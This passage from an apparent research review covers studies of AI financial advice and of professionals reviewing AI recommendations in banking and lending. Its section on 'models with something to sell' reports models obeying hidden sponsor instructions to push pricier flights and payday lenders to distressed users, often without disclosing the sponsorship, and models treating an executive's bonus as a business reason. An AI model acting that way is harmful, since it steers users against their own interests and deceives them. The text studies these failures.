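The researchers later ran 90 more prompts on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and found the same five risks, with even higher charges and more concentration in a few industries. Those models are now old too. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, which recommended mostly diversified share funds. It put only 2% to 3% of a typical holder's wealth into individual shares and a similar amount into assets such as gold and cryptocurrency. The two studies used different prompts, but the newer model seems to recommend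 individual shares much less.

### Models and advisors with the same clients

Neither benchmark is what a real client would otherwise receive. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared AI advice with that of 190 human private-banking advisors in Western Europe. The advisors read descriptions of ten fictional wealthy clients and chose one of seven portfolios for each, from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest). GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite then did the same task.

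The advisors' average choice was 3.68. GPT-4o's was only 0.19 lower when its prompt contained nothing about the advisor, but Gemini's was 1.15 lower. Moving one step down the scale lowered expected return by roughly one percentage point a year and barely reduced long-run volatility. The models' choices also varied less from client to client than the advisors' did, which fits Ross and Lo's finding that models leave much of the information they have about a client unused.

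The published version of the study covers nine models. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most configurations were still more cautious than the advisors, but some newer models recommended more risk, and one configuration of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisors' overall spread of choices. An advisor who had learned to correct for an older tool's caution could therefore make a newer tool's advice worse.

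The most cautious configuration would turn £100,000 into about £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 for the average human recommendation. A typical advisor's fee of 1% a year would reduce the human figure to £190,300, removing nearly all of its advantage. But that comparison assumes the client uses either an advisor or an AI. If an advisor charged 1% and passed on the most cautious AI portfolio unchanged, the client would end up with only about £155,000 under the same assumptions.

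These sums depend on shares continuing to earn more than safer investments, and no one knows which portfolio was right for each fictional client. The advisors also answered in late 2019 and early 2020, years before the models did. So the study is stronger evidence that models and advisors differ than that the advisors were right.

The supplier's name does not reliably predict these differences. Gemini gave the most cautious results in *Financial advice behavior*, but *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that Gemini's default answers were moderately risky and Llama's were more cautious. The tasks and versions differed, so a firm would need to test the exact configuration it plans to use, and retest it after an update. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) gave the same 1,000 investor profiles to newer models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7),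 though suppliers have since released stronger ones.

### Who gains and who loses from following a chatbot

Choukhmane and colleagues asked what would happen to people who followed AI advice for life. They had about 1,000 American adults write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. For each year of each life, they picked a request written by a real person of similar age, income and employment, replaced the figures with the simulated person's own, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A smaller model converted the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. Random changes in jobs, pay and markets then determined the person's circumstances the following year.

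Most people would be better off following the advice than doing what they do now. A third of the respondents owned no shares, while over 99% of people following the advice would own some. In every age group, more than 20% of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but almost everyone following the advice would have substantial savings by age 30. People who now save little and don't invest would therefore gain the most. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

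The comparison favors the chatbot because the simulated people follow its advice exactly for decades, while the real people's savings reflect whatever happened in their lives. Many sensible savings plans would look good in such a comparison. But the study does show that the advice was broadly sound, so many of the drafts Helen's advisor reviews may deserve approval.

The advice was weaker on details. When simulated people lost their jobs, it had them cut spending by about half, even if they had savings to draw on. For retirees, it usually kept withdrawals within 4% of savings a year, a popular rule of thumb, so they died with money they could have spent. It also let portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them.

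Some of these problems came from the prompts. The researchers wrote a more professional prompt that included the person's full financial details, assumptions about returns and an instruction to act as a trained advisor. With this prompt, spending fell less after a job loss, and the share of withdrawals within the 4% limit dropped from more than 85% to about 9%, but the portfolios still drifted. Tools for advisors can draw on a client's whole file, so they may avoid some of the flaws consumers encounter when they use a chatbot alone.

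Not everyone would gain equally. The table shows how much less wealth some groups would have at 60 if they followed the advice.

| Whose requests the model answered | Wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People with low financial literacy, compared with high | 4.1% lower | Less in shares |
| People who had never used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | 5.7% lower | Less saving |
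| Women, compared with men | 4.1% lower | Less in shares |

To find out why women got different advice, the researchers took requests that didn't mention gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. The advice put 0.92 percentage points less in shares when a woman rather than a man had written the request, whichever label it carried. Adding the female label instead of the male one lowered the share allocation by a further 0.54 points, whoever had written the request.

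The model may have been making a reasonable guess about risk tolerance or repeating a stereotype, and Choukhmane and colleagues don't claim to know which. No advisor could see a tilt of 0.54 points, about £970 of Helen's £180,000, in one draft. In Ross and Lo's tests without web search, at least 89% of the percentages that models recommended were multiples of five. If advice is rounded like this, the tilt might mean that about one woman in nine gets five points less in shares than she otherwise would, while the rest get the same advice as a man.

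### Models with something to sell

The biases described so far were unintended, but a supplier could also add one deliberately through an instruction that the user never sees. Wu and colleagues tested this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026) by having 23 models act as travel assistants for a website with airline sponsors. The user could fly to Mumbai on a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500, or on one without a sponsor for $500 to $700. A majority of the models recommended the sponsored flight.

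Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. In another test, the user had already chosen the cheaper flight. The downloadable models still brought up the sponsored alternative in 42% of cases, usually without making the sponsorship clear.

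One part of the study is closer to financial advice. The researchers told the models to promote certain payday lenders, which offer small, expensive loans, and then had a user describe financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000.

Asking first for a neutral comparison table cut recommendations of the sponsored flight from 47% to 1% for the downloadable models, and to zero for the OpenAI models. An advisor could easily ask for a similar table of funds and charges. Such a table works best when the better option is obviously cheaper, as it was with the flights. It would help less with three funds that cost about the same and suit Helen about equally well.

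The pattern has held up in newer downloadable models, including two from 2026, but Maier and colleagues did not retest the Claude, Gemini or Grok models from the original study. The tests show that many models will follow a commercial instruction against the user's interests, but because they used a simulated booking site, they don't show how many financial tools contain such instructions. In an experiment in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a chatbot that promoted the worse of two funds cut the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points.

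A model may promote a product without being instructed to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) studied models that advised company executives whose bonuses depended on the decision. In one trial, the model calculated that ending a research programme would save $75,000, enough to lift profits past the target for the chief executive's $250,000 bonus. The study found that models can mention a bonus openly and present earning it as a business reason rather than a conflict of interest to set aside. Executives are not financial clients, but a tool with data on which products paid Helen's advisor most might treat the commission the same way.

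### The cash in Schwab's portfolios

Regulators have already dealt with hidden bias in automated advice, though the case involved no language model. In March 2015 the American brokerage Charles Schwab launched a robo-advisor that charged no advisory fee. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel, the service put a fixed percentage of each account into cash and deposited it with Schwab's own bank. The bank lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

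Schwab told clients that a disciplined method determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, reported in *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) that the firm's internal analyses showed its allocations would be less profitable for clients under most market conditions. The SEC's enforcement director said in a statement carried by Retirement Income Journal that the amount of cash "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make." Schwab's subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the charges.

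An example with invented numbers shows how the tilt worked. A client has $100,000, of which $15,000 is in cash. The bank pays the client 0.5% interest on the cash and lends it out at 3%, so it keeps $375 a year, equivalent to a fee of nearly 0.4% of the whole account. If the client's other investments return 5%, holding the cash costs the client $675 a year in lost returns. Neither amount would appear as a charge on a statement.

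Clients could see the cash in their portfolios, but they could not tell from a single portfolio whether it was there as a precaution or to earn interest for the bank. Cash made up 6% to 29.4% of portfolios between 2015 and 2018, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). A cautious investor might reasonably hold that much, and the cash would have looked wise in a year when markets fell.

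Comparing many clients would have shown that they all held at least 6% in cash, but that could still have reflected an honest investment philosophy. The firm's internal analyses were much stronger evidence. For an AI tool, the equivalent would be its hidden instructions, the list of products it may recommend and the supplier's contracts with fund companies, none of which an advisor sees by reading only the drafts.

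### Errors that human advisors already make

Human advisors also recommend expensive investments and chase trends. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared Canadian advisors' own investments with their clients'. The advisors traded often, chased past returns and bought expensive, actively managed funds for themselves as well as for their clients. They kept doing so after they left the industry and had no clients to impress. Many evidently believed in their bad advice, so removing commissions would not have corrected it.

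Baeckström and Matkovskyy also found that advisors who held more shares tended to have clients who held more, though the link was weaker among older and more experienced advisors. With the fictional clients, the link appeared only in recommendations of the riskiest portfolios. Gemini's recommendations showed the same pattern when its prompt described the advisor's background and personal investments, even though the prompt also said to disregard them. The pattern disappeared when the researchers removed the description, and GPT-4o showed essentially none of it with or without the description. Firms that personalise a tool to each advisor may therefore be adding a bias that the advisor is unlikely to recognise.

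Choukhmane and colleagues cite studies that found gender differences with human advisors too. As with GPT-5.2, the differences came partly from what clients asked and partly from how the advisor treated them. But bias is easier to measure in an AI tool. Ross and Lo could give a model 1,000 clients and vary every characteristic, whereas Baeckström and Matkovskyy could ask each busy professional about only ten clients.

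King's College London reports that the researchers favour having AI write a first draft for a professional to challenge or override, although they did not test this arrangement. Human review works best when the advisor and the tool make different mistakes. An advisor who usually recommends plenty of shares would probably question a very cautious draft, but an advisor who personally owns expensive active funds is much less likely to object when a draft recommends one. If a study counted only the flawed drafts that advisors approved, this approval could look like overreliance, even though the advisor would have recommended the same fund without AI. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what the same professionals would have decided on their own.

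## Experiments with bank staff and other professionals who review AI recommendations

Researchers can learn what professionals would have decided without AI by asking for their decision both before and after they see its output. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) did this with staff at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The bankers advised real customers on investments and had the final say over the advice, so their position was similar to that of Helen's advisor.

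### What bankers did with an AI's ratings

The bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans, where a customer lends money to a stranger and earns interest unless the borrower defaults. Yang and colleagues trained a model on about 1.06 million past loans to predict defaults from seven facts, including the loan's size and interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation. It correctly predicted the outcome of 73% of loans not used in training, which is typical for this kind of task.

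In September 2021, 27 bankers from two branches took part in an experiment. Each assessed ten loans drawn from a set of 24. They saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI model, rated its risk on a seven-level scale and recommended whether to invest. Then they saw the AI's risk rating and gave their final answers. The researchers withheld the AI's own verdict on whether to invest, so that the bankers would have to think about the rating instead of accepting a yes or no. The researchers also picked one first answer and one final answer from each banker and paid €10 for each correct one.

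The bankers moved closer to the AI's rating after seeing it, but their final risk ratings still differed from the AI's by almost one level on average, and 30% of their final recommendations differed from the AI's. In slides for an earlier talk about the project, Li, Yang and colleagues reported that the bankers' recommendations became more accurate once they had seen the AI's output. However, the bankers' final recommendations were right about three percentage points less often than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

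These figures also give a rough catch rate. There are only two possible recommendations, so whenever a banker and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. The AI was wrong on three of the ten loans that the researchers later showed to customers. If it was wrong equally often across the whole set, 200 recommendations would divide like this:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Banker agreed with the AI | 107 | 33 |
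| Banker disagreed | 33 | 27 |

The bankers caught 27 of the AI's 60 errors (45%) and overruled 33 of its 140 correct recommendations (24%). If the AI was wrong on 40% of the loans, they caught only about a third of its errors. Either way, the bankers had some ability to tell good recommendations from bad, but they introduced slightly more errors than they fixed.

The ten loans shown to customers are consistent with this pattern. For each loan, the researchers used the bankers' most common advice. The AI and the bankers were each right on seven loans and disagreed on two, so the bankers must have corrected one of the AI's three errors, left the other two uncorrected and changed one correct recommendation to a wrong one.

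The 45% probably understates how well the bankers reviewed the recommendations. Yang and colleagues counted a recommendation to invest as wrong whenever the loan defaulted, even if nobody could have foreseen the default from the seven facts. A loan with a 20% chance of default can be a good investment, but one in five such loans will default. Some of the 33 errors that the bankers accepted were therefore surely bad luck rather than overreliance.

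### A biased AI that people mostly ignored

A bias across many decisions is harder to spot than a single bad loan. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals would resist such a bias. In the summer of 2023, the researchers, most of them from the European Commission, recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources.

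The researchers needed borrowers and job applicants whose performance they could measure, so they asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job. The same people received a small loan that tripled in value, and decided how much of it to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" AI used age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

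Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. People with an AI saw its grade for each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid each professional according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed.

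Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time, but few came close to doing so. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points better, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. As a result, people with an AI earned no more than people without one. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

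Participants followed the generic AI as closely as the fair one, despite the warning. Everyone with the generic AI received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have followed the AI more closely without it.

The generic AI still changed who was successful. Participants without an AI favoured women over men. Those with the fair AI treated men and women about equally, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians.

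People can ignore most of an AI's advice and still absorb its bias, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose professionals face 1,000 pairs of a man and a woman with similar profiles. Without AI, they choose the woman 520 times. With the AI's advice, they switch from the woman to the man in 40 cases, so they choose the woman only 480 times. The advice has changed just 4% of the decisions, but all in the same direction, so the group now favours men. The AI's bias doesn't cancel out the way people's overrides partly do, because people overrule an AI for varied reasons.

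The same could happen with a tool that favours a firm's own fund. Suppose a firm has 5,000 clients with savings like Helen's, and the tool sways its sceptical advisors towards the firm's fund for only 3% of clients. Those 150 clients would each pay an extra £450 a year, or £67,500 a year in total.

The participants also had little reason to resist the generic AI. It was about 92% accurate, compared with 85% for the other AI, although the researchers had no separate group of people to confirm this on. A banker who earned money only when borrowers repaid could therefore gain by following it. The researchers also interviewed 13 participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. Both points fit Athey and colleagues' model. An advisor whose firm profits from a tool's bias is in a similar position.

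Before the task, the researchers asked participants what kind of applicant they preferred, and these preferences also influenced their choices. The influence was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI, so the generic AI apparently added its own bias without strengthening participants' existing biases.

Professionals may give AI more attention at work than they did in the experiment. The payments were only a few euros, and participants predicted how well strangers would add up numbers or repay money in a game. Interviewees doubted that an AI could grade an interview at all and complained that they never learned whether the AI had been right. A bank employee who has watched a tool make good predictions for a year might follow it much more closely.

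### Loan officers who improved on the algorithm

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which loan officers decided on an application alone, then decided again after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. The researchers varied how much information the officers had about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The officers' final decisions were better than both their first decisions and the algorithm's.

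Tian Lu of Arizona State University said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The improvement came from a few cases in which officers corrected its mistakes. They did this best when the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other or didn't fit the applicant. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusing a loan while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record as important factors. Officers were more likely to disagree with such contradictory recommendations, and more likely to be right when they did.

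This is encouraging for advisors, since AI drafts can also contradict themselves, as one of GPT-4o's did in Ross and Lo's audit. But looking for contradictions wouldn't have helped Helen, because a draft can be consistent without mentioning her guarantee.

According to Lu's research summary, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, showing officers the algorithm's reasons improved the combined decisions when officers had rich information about the applicant but worsened them when officers had little. Officers with little information presumably could not check a reason that sounded plausible.

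A related experiment with a large Asian microloan company found the same pattern. In *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025), officers added nothing to the AI's decisions if they had only a large amount of information or only the AI's explanations. They improved on the AI when they had both. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) gives the default rates:

| Who decided | Information on each applicant | Loans that defaulted |
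|---|---|---|
| The company, before it introduced AI | Usual information | 12.8% |
| Officers alone | About 70 facts | 10.6% |
| AI alone | About 70 facts | 5.2% |
| Officers who saw the AI's explanations | About 70 facts | 3.1% |

If the officers approved as many loans as the AI would have, the fall from 5.2% to 3.1% means they stopped about 40% of the bad loans the AI would have let through. This is close to the rough estimate for the German bankers, although the officers introduced fewer errors of their own. If the officers approved fewer loans, some of the improvement may have come from rejecting more applicants, including some who would have repaid.

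Lu reported evidence from *The Power of Disagreement* against that explanation. The officers in that study wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Lu considers this a gain in fairness as well as accuracy, because wrongly refusing someone a loan harms them.

Officers also reduced a gender bias in the related experiment. The AI had treated online gaming as a sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men, and the officers narrowed the gap when they reconsidered its decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues found that human oversight did not prevent discrimination, but the two studies made different comparisons. Lu and Zhang compared the officers with AI alone, whereas Gaudeul and colleagues compared people who had a biased AI with people who had none. People who review a biased AI may well end up somewhere between its bias and their own, which would make them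 less biased than the AI but more biased than they would have been without it.

The officers may not have recognised the bias as unfair, either. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* also describes research by Lu and other colleagues in which human evaluators of microloans favoured women. If the officers in this experiment also favoured women, their bias may have cancelled out part of the AI's.

### Knowing something the AI does not

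The German bankers had the same seven facts as the AI, which may explain why they could not improve on it. Reviewers in other studies did better when they had information the AI lacked. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the reviewers were loan officers at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI uses over 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much and on what terms. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

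Chen and colleagues compared the profits on loans that the company approved in 2024 with their estimate of what the company would have earned on the AI's terms. The officers increased profits on average, and by more when their notes included facts that would be hard for an AI to obtain, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why the borrower had been involved in a lawsuit. The couple's travel spending in McMahon's example is a similar fact in financial advice.

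The officers added less at the busiest times of day and on working days around national holidays, when they were probably tired. Parasuraman and Manzey's theory of attention would predict this. They also added less in cases where they seemed to distrust the algorithm. These effects were modest. The largest was about 24% of a standard deviation, or roughly 1.4% of the amount lent.

These figures come from the company's records, not an experiment, and cover only loans that officers approved, so they leave out good borrowers whom the officers turned away. The comparison also assumes that each borrower would have repaid or defaulted the same way on the AI's terms. If a borrower defaulted because an officer lent too much, the estimate would miss part of the harm.

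Two experiments give some support to the idea that reviewers are useful because of their outside knowledge. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave a random half of a large group of lenders a slider for adjusting a machine's credit scores. According to Chen and colleagues, those with the slider reduced their credit risk more than the others did, especially for private clients without social media accounts, about whom the machine may have had less information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but that contextual information did.

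This suggests that an advisor could gain more from talking with Helen than from rereading the draft. But if the advisor comes to rely on the summary from a tool that transcribes the conversation and reads the client's papers, the advisor and the AI will have the same facts and probably the same gaps.

### Prompting reviewers to disagree

The experiment in *The Power of Disagreement* varied what loan officers could see, not how sceptical they were told to be. ASU News describes the officers as having been encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically, but the experiment did not test whether telling advisors to be sceptical reduces overreliance. Lu says that seeing the algorithm's reasons helped officers disagree in the right cases, without making them disagree much more often. Officers who disagreed too much made worse decisions.

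A general instruction to disagree with the AI could therefore do harm. Suppose 50 of a firm's 1,000 drafts are flawed and the firm tells its advisors to reject 100. Advisors who can't tell which drafts are flawed would reject about five flawed drafts and 95 sound ones. The German bankers overruled the AI roughly twice as often when it was wrong as when it was right, and advisors with the same ability would reject about nine flawed drafts and 91 sound ones. Most of the extra work would go into redoing good advice, and clients would wait longer for it.

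Lu and three colleagues tested a gentler prompt in another microlending experiment, which *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* summarises. They presented the human evaluators as the main authority and the AI as support. These evaluators processed information more deeply, used the AI's recommendations more selectively and felt more responsible for the outcome. Their decisions were no worse and the work was no more demanding. The summary does not report that they caught more errors, so it isn't yet clear that the prompt improves decisions.

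The same researchers did improve evaluators' accuracy with a prompt that asked them to imagine the borrower's perspective and consider the borrower's circumstances. It may have worked because it directed attention to the individual case rather than the AI. An advisor who followed it might think about what Helen will live on at 66, and so be more likely to ask about guaranteed income.

Firms could also require advisors to reach their own view before they open the draft. The evidence that this helps is weak. The bankers and the loan officers all decided first, so neither experiment can show whether it helped. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, the physicians who answered first did worse than the others when the AI failed. But the requirement would leave a record of what advisors would have done without the AI, which a firm could use to measure how often they catch the AI's errors.

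Firms can also change who sees the AI's recommendations. Lu and colleagues tried this in the purchasing department of a Chinese environmental technology firm. When the buyers saw the recommendations, they made less effort and relied on the AI too much, and the firm's costs rose. When only their managers saw them, the buyers worked harder, apparently because they felt monitored and had to compete with the AI. A financial firm could do the same by having advisors write their own recommendations and giving the AI's version to whoever reviews the files. But it would lose much of the time AI saves, which is the main reason many firms buy these tools.

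Changing how firms reward reviewers has had mixed results. In July 2024 the lender that Chen and colleagues studied began to judge its officers explicitly on the quality of the loans they approved as well as the number. After that, officers made better use of what they learned from borrowers, and conflicts of interest such as personal ties to a borrower did less damage. But fatigue and distrust of the algorithm did more damage. The theory that people miss errors because they are trying to save effort predicts both improvements. The greater damage from fatigue suggests that rewards can't fully make up for it.

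Participants in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, along with data that shows reviewers their own possible biases. Feedback would be easier to arrange in lending than in financial advice, because many lending mistakes eventually show up as defaults. A firm that gives financial advice could instead plant flaws in some of the AI's drafts and tell advisors afterwards which ones they had missed.

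### Customers trusted the advice more when a banker was involved

The bankers' review of the AI's ratings also affected the people who received the advice. In October and November 2021, Yang and colleagues recruited 137 customers who were visiting the two branches, and analysed the answers of 130. For each of ten loans, customers had €100 and decided whether to invest it, once before receiving advice and once after. A lottery would pay at least a tenth of the customers the real result of one of their decisions.

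The researchers told one group that the advice came from an AI and a second group that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but did not learn that the banker had used AI.

On four loans, the AI's advice was identical to the bankers' advice, so the first two groups differed only in what they believed about its source. Customers' final decisions matched the advice 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79% of the time when a banker was involved. Over all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, a banker's involvement raised the match rate by 15.5 percentage points. The increase was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer loans, though the increase for safer loans could be chance.

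The third group, which did not know about the AI, followed the advice about as closely as the second. This is evidence against the explanation that customers expected a banker and an AI to correct each other's mistakes. The researchers also ran an online experiment in 2024 and analysed the answers of 87 German speakers. This time all the participants received identical advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. They still followed it more when a banker was involved, by about 7 percentage points. This was evidently not because they thought bankers were especially accurate. When they guessed the accuracy of different advisors earlier in the experiment, their average guess for a banker was significantly below 70%.

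Yang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to *emotional trust*, or feeling comfortable relying on the advisor, whatever one thinks of the advisor's competence. In the online experiment, participants who were unsure of their own decisions felt more emotional trust when a banker was involved. Participants with more emotional trust followed the advice more.

The evidence that emotional trust explains the banker's effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. When the researchers took emotional trust into account, the effect fell only from 7.1 to 5.9 percentage points, so emotional trust seems to account for about a sixth of it. Participants also rated their trust after making their decisions, so people who had followed the advice may have reported more trust to justify their decision. In their earlier slides, Li and colleagues described a different online experiment with 300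 participants and concluded that social influence from the banker was the driving factor.

Whichever explanation is right, customers' extra trust did not depend on whether the advice was good. Seven of the ten recommendations were correct. If customers follow correct and incorrect advice equally often, those who follow 68% of the recommendations act on an average of 4.8 correct and 2.0 incorrect ones, while those who follow 79% act on 5.5 and 2.4. Most of the additional advice they followed was therefore correct, and the researchers estimate that customers' payoffs were 45% higher when a banker was involved. If only three of the ten recommendations had been correct, most of the additional advice followed would have been incorrect. Yang and colleagues warn that customers may be worse off if the AI is unreliable.

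These percentages can replace the invented ones in the earlier example, where Helen relaxes because her advisor has approved the report. If customers reject 32% of flawed recommendations from an AI alone but only 21% once a banker is involved, the banker must catch about 14% of the flawed recommendations to offset the drop in customer rejections. With the larger effect, a drop of 15.5 points, the banker must catch about 18%.

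The bankers' catch rate of roughly 45% is well above both figures. But the bankers also changed some correct recommendations to incorrect ones, so customers did not receive fewer bad recommendations overall. Human review still increased customers' trust in the advice in this experiment.

### Do professionals accept flawed recommendations?

In the lending experiments, the bankers overruled the AI on three loans in ten, and the professionals who chose between applicants mostly ignored it. These results clearly contradict the claim that professionals approve whatever an AI recommends. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports similar independence in college admissions. In a randomised field experiment, arbitrary differences in an algorithm's predictions had little effect on the experts' decisions.

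But professionals who often disagree with an AI can still miss many of its errors. In lending, they caught roughly 40% to 45% of the errors, although some errors were impossible to foresee. The results on discrimination also show that people can absorb an AI's bias even when they reject much of its advice. For a client, missed errors and absorbed bias may matter more than whether the advisor generally trusts AI.

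There is also evidence of outright overreliance, as with the buyers in the Chinese purchasing department. An earlier example is Dell'Acqua's field experiment *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés. It tested the effort theory's prediction that a better AI can make joint decisions worse. According to Yang and colleagues, recruiters screened résumés less well because they trusted a high-performing AI too much.

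The quality of the AI may explain part of the difference between the recruiters and the bankers. The bankers' AI was wrong about 30% of the time, and the theory predicts that people will stay alert when an AI is that unreliable. Staff who are vigilant with a mediocre tool may become less vigilant when their firm adopts a better one.

The experiment at the savings bank also gave the bankers unusual help in resisting the AI's influence. They had to decide for themselves first, they never saw its decision on whether to invest, and they earned money for accuracy. Helen's advisor, by contrast, starts with a finished draft that contains a recommendation and reasons for it, and may be paid the same whether or not the draft is right.

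Lending is also simpler than financial advice. A loan officer approves or rejects an application, and the borrower later repays or defaults. But several portfolios may be reasonable for Helen, and a bad one may do well for years by luck. A draft financial plan contains dozens of linked assumptions, any of which could be wrong, whereas the bankers had only a risk rating to assess.

None of these lending experiments had professionals review a recommendation written by a language model. The nearest evidence is about loan applications. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 applications, and the researchers varied how many applicants had used a language model to write theirs. When 15% to 30% had, the evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers, and defaults did not increase. When 60% to 75% had, the applications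 looked so alike that the evaluators made less effort, became more reluctant to approve loans and made worse decisions. Advisors might also make less effort if all their AI drafts read equally well, though they could approve too much rather than too little.

The comparison of the bankers' advice with the AI's on the customers' ten loans also depends on only three incorrect recommendations, and the researchers did not plant any flaws with known correct answers. But errors made up a large share of all recommendations. Signal detection theory predicts that advisors would catch a much smaller share of errors if their tool were wrong in only one of every hundred drafts.

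The bankers spent only about ten minutes on the task, which was too short for them to get used to an AI that was nearly always right or to lose their skill at assessing loans without it.

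## Whether professionals lose skill over months and years

An advisor who catches half of an AI tool's errors today may catch fewer after using it for five years. If the advisor's knowledge has faded, a lighter workload or a bonus won't restore it. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to follow people for months or years and measure how well they work without the tool. Few have done so, and they have mostly studied accountants and doctors.

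### The theory of technology dominance

Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published the *theory of technology dominance* in 1998. Large professional firms had expected a great deal from expert systems, early AI programs that made specialists' knowledge available to other staff, but had almost entirely abandoned them within about a decade. Arnold and Sutton wanted to explain why, and to predict how such systems would affect their users. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) compares the original theory with a revised version.

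The theory starts with reliance, which means using a system's reasoning and output in one's own decision. Beginners rely on a system more than people with moderate experience. Experienced people rely on it more when the task is difficult, especially if they know the system well and it seems to reason as an expert would. An advisor with 20 years' experience might therefore ignore a tool's advice on a simple savings plan but depend on it for a pension transfer like Helen's.

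Reliance is riskier for novices because they may enter the wrong information and know too little to judge whether the answer is reasonable. Experts can treat the system as an "electronic colleague" whose opinion they weigh against their own. The theory predicts that experts who work this way will make better decisions, provided they stay involved.

According to the theory, reliance erodes expertise over the years because experienced people get out of practice and novices never do the detailed work that taught their predecessors. Sutton and colleagues describe expertise as a large store of patterns in memory. An advisor who has read hundreds of old policies may suspect a guarantee as soon as a client mentions a pension from the early 1990s, but a trainee who has seen only the figures a tool extracted has no reason to suspect one.

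Later studies mostly support the prediction about novices. In a 2004 experiment on bankruptcy cases, for example, an AI system made novices' decisions more biased and experts' decisions less biased.

The evidence that people lose skill is weaker. McCall and colleagues (2008) trained some management accountants with a searchable computer system and others with printed materials. The computer group did better on projects during the training, but worse several weeks later, when neither group could look anything up. Dowling and colleagues (2008) asked auditors to identify risks by hand. Auditors whose firms used software that led them through fixed steps did worse than auditors whose firms used more flexible software. But the auditors were not randomly assigned to firms, so differences in hiring or training could explain the gap.

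Sutton and Arnold were also assessing their own theory. Their main evidence that experienced staff lose skill comes from one organisation, apparently the accounting firm that other researchers later described in detail.

### An accounting firm that removed its software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Its accountants tracked clients' *fixed assets*, such as buildings and machinery, which lose value each year. A client's accounts and tax return may record this loss differently. For example, in the first year of owning a €100,000 machine, a client might deduct €10,000 in its accounts but €25,000 on its tax return. Someone has to record the €15,000 difference and track it for years.

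The accountants did much of this work by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a specialised program. It calculated the figures and produced reports that looked like the official tax form. In 2015 the firm's managers moved everything to a single accounting system that could not do this, and the accountants went back to spreadsheets.

Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns, because the accountants did not know the old program had been doing it. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's supplier to find and correct the errors.

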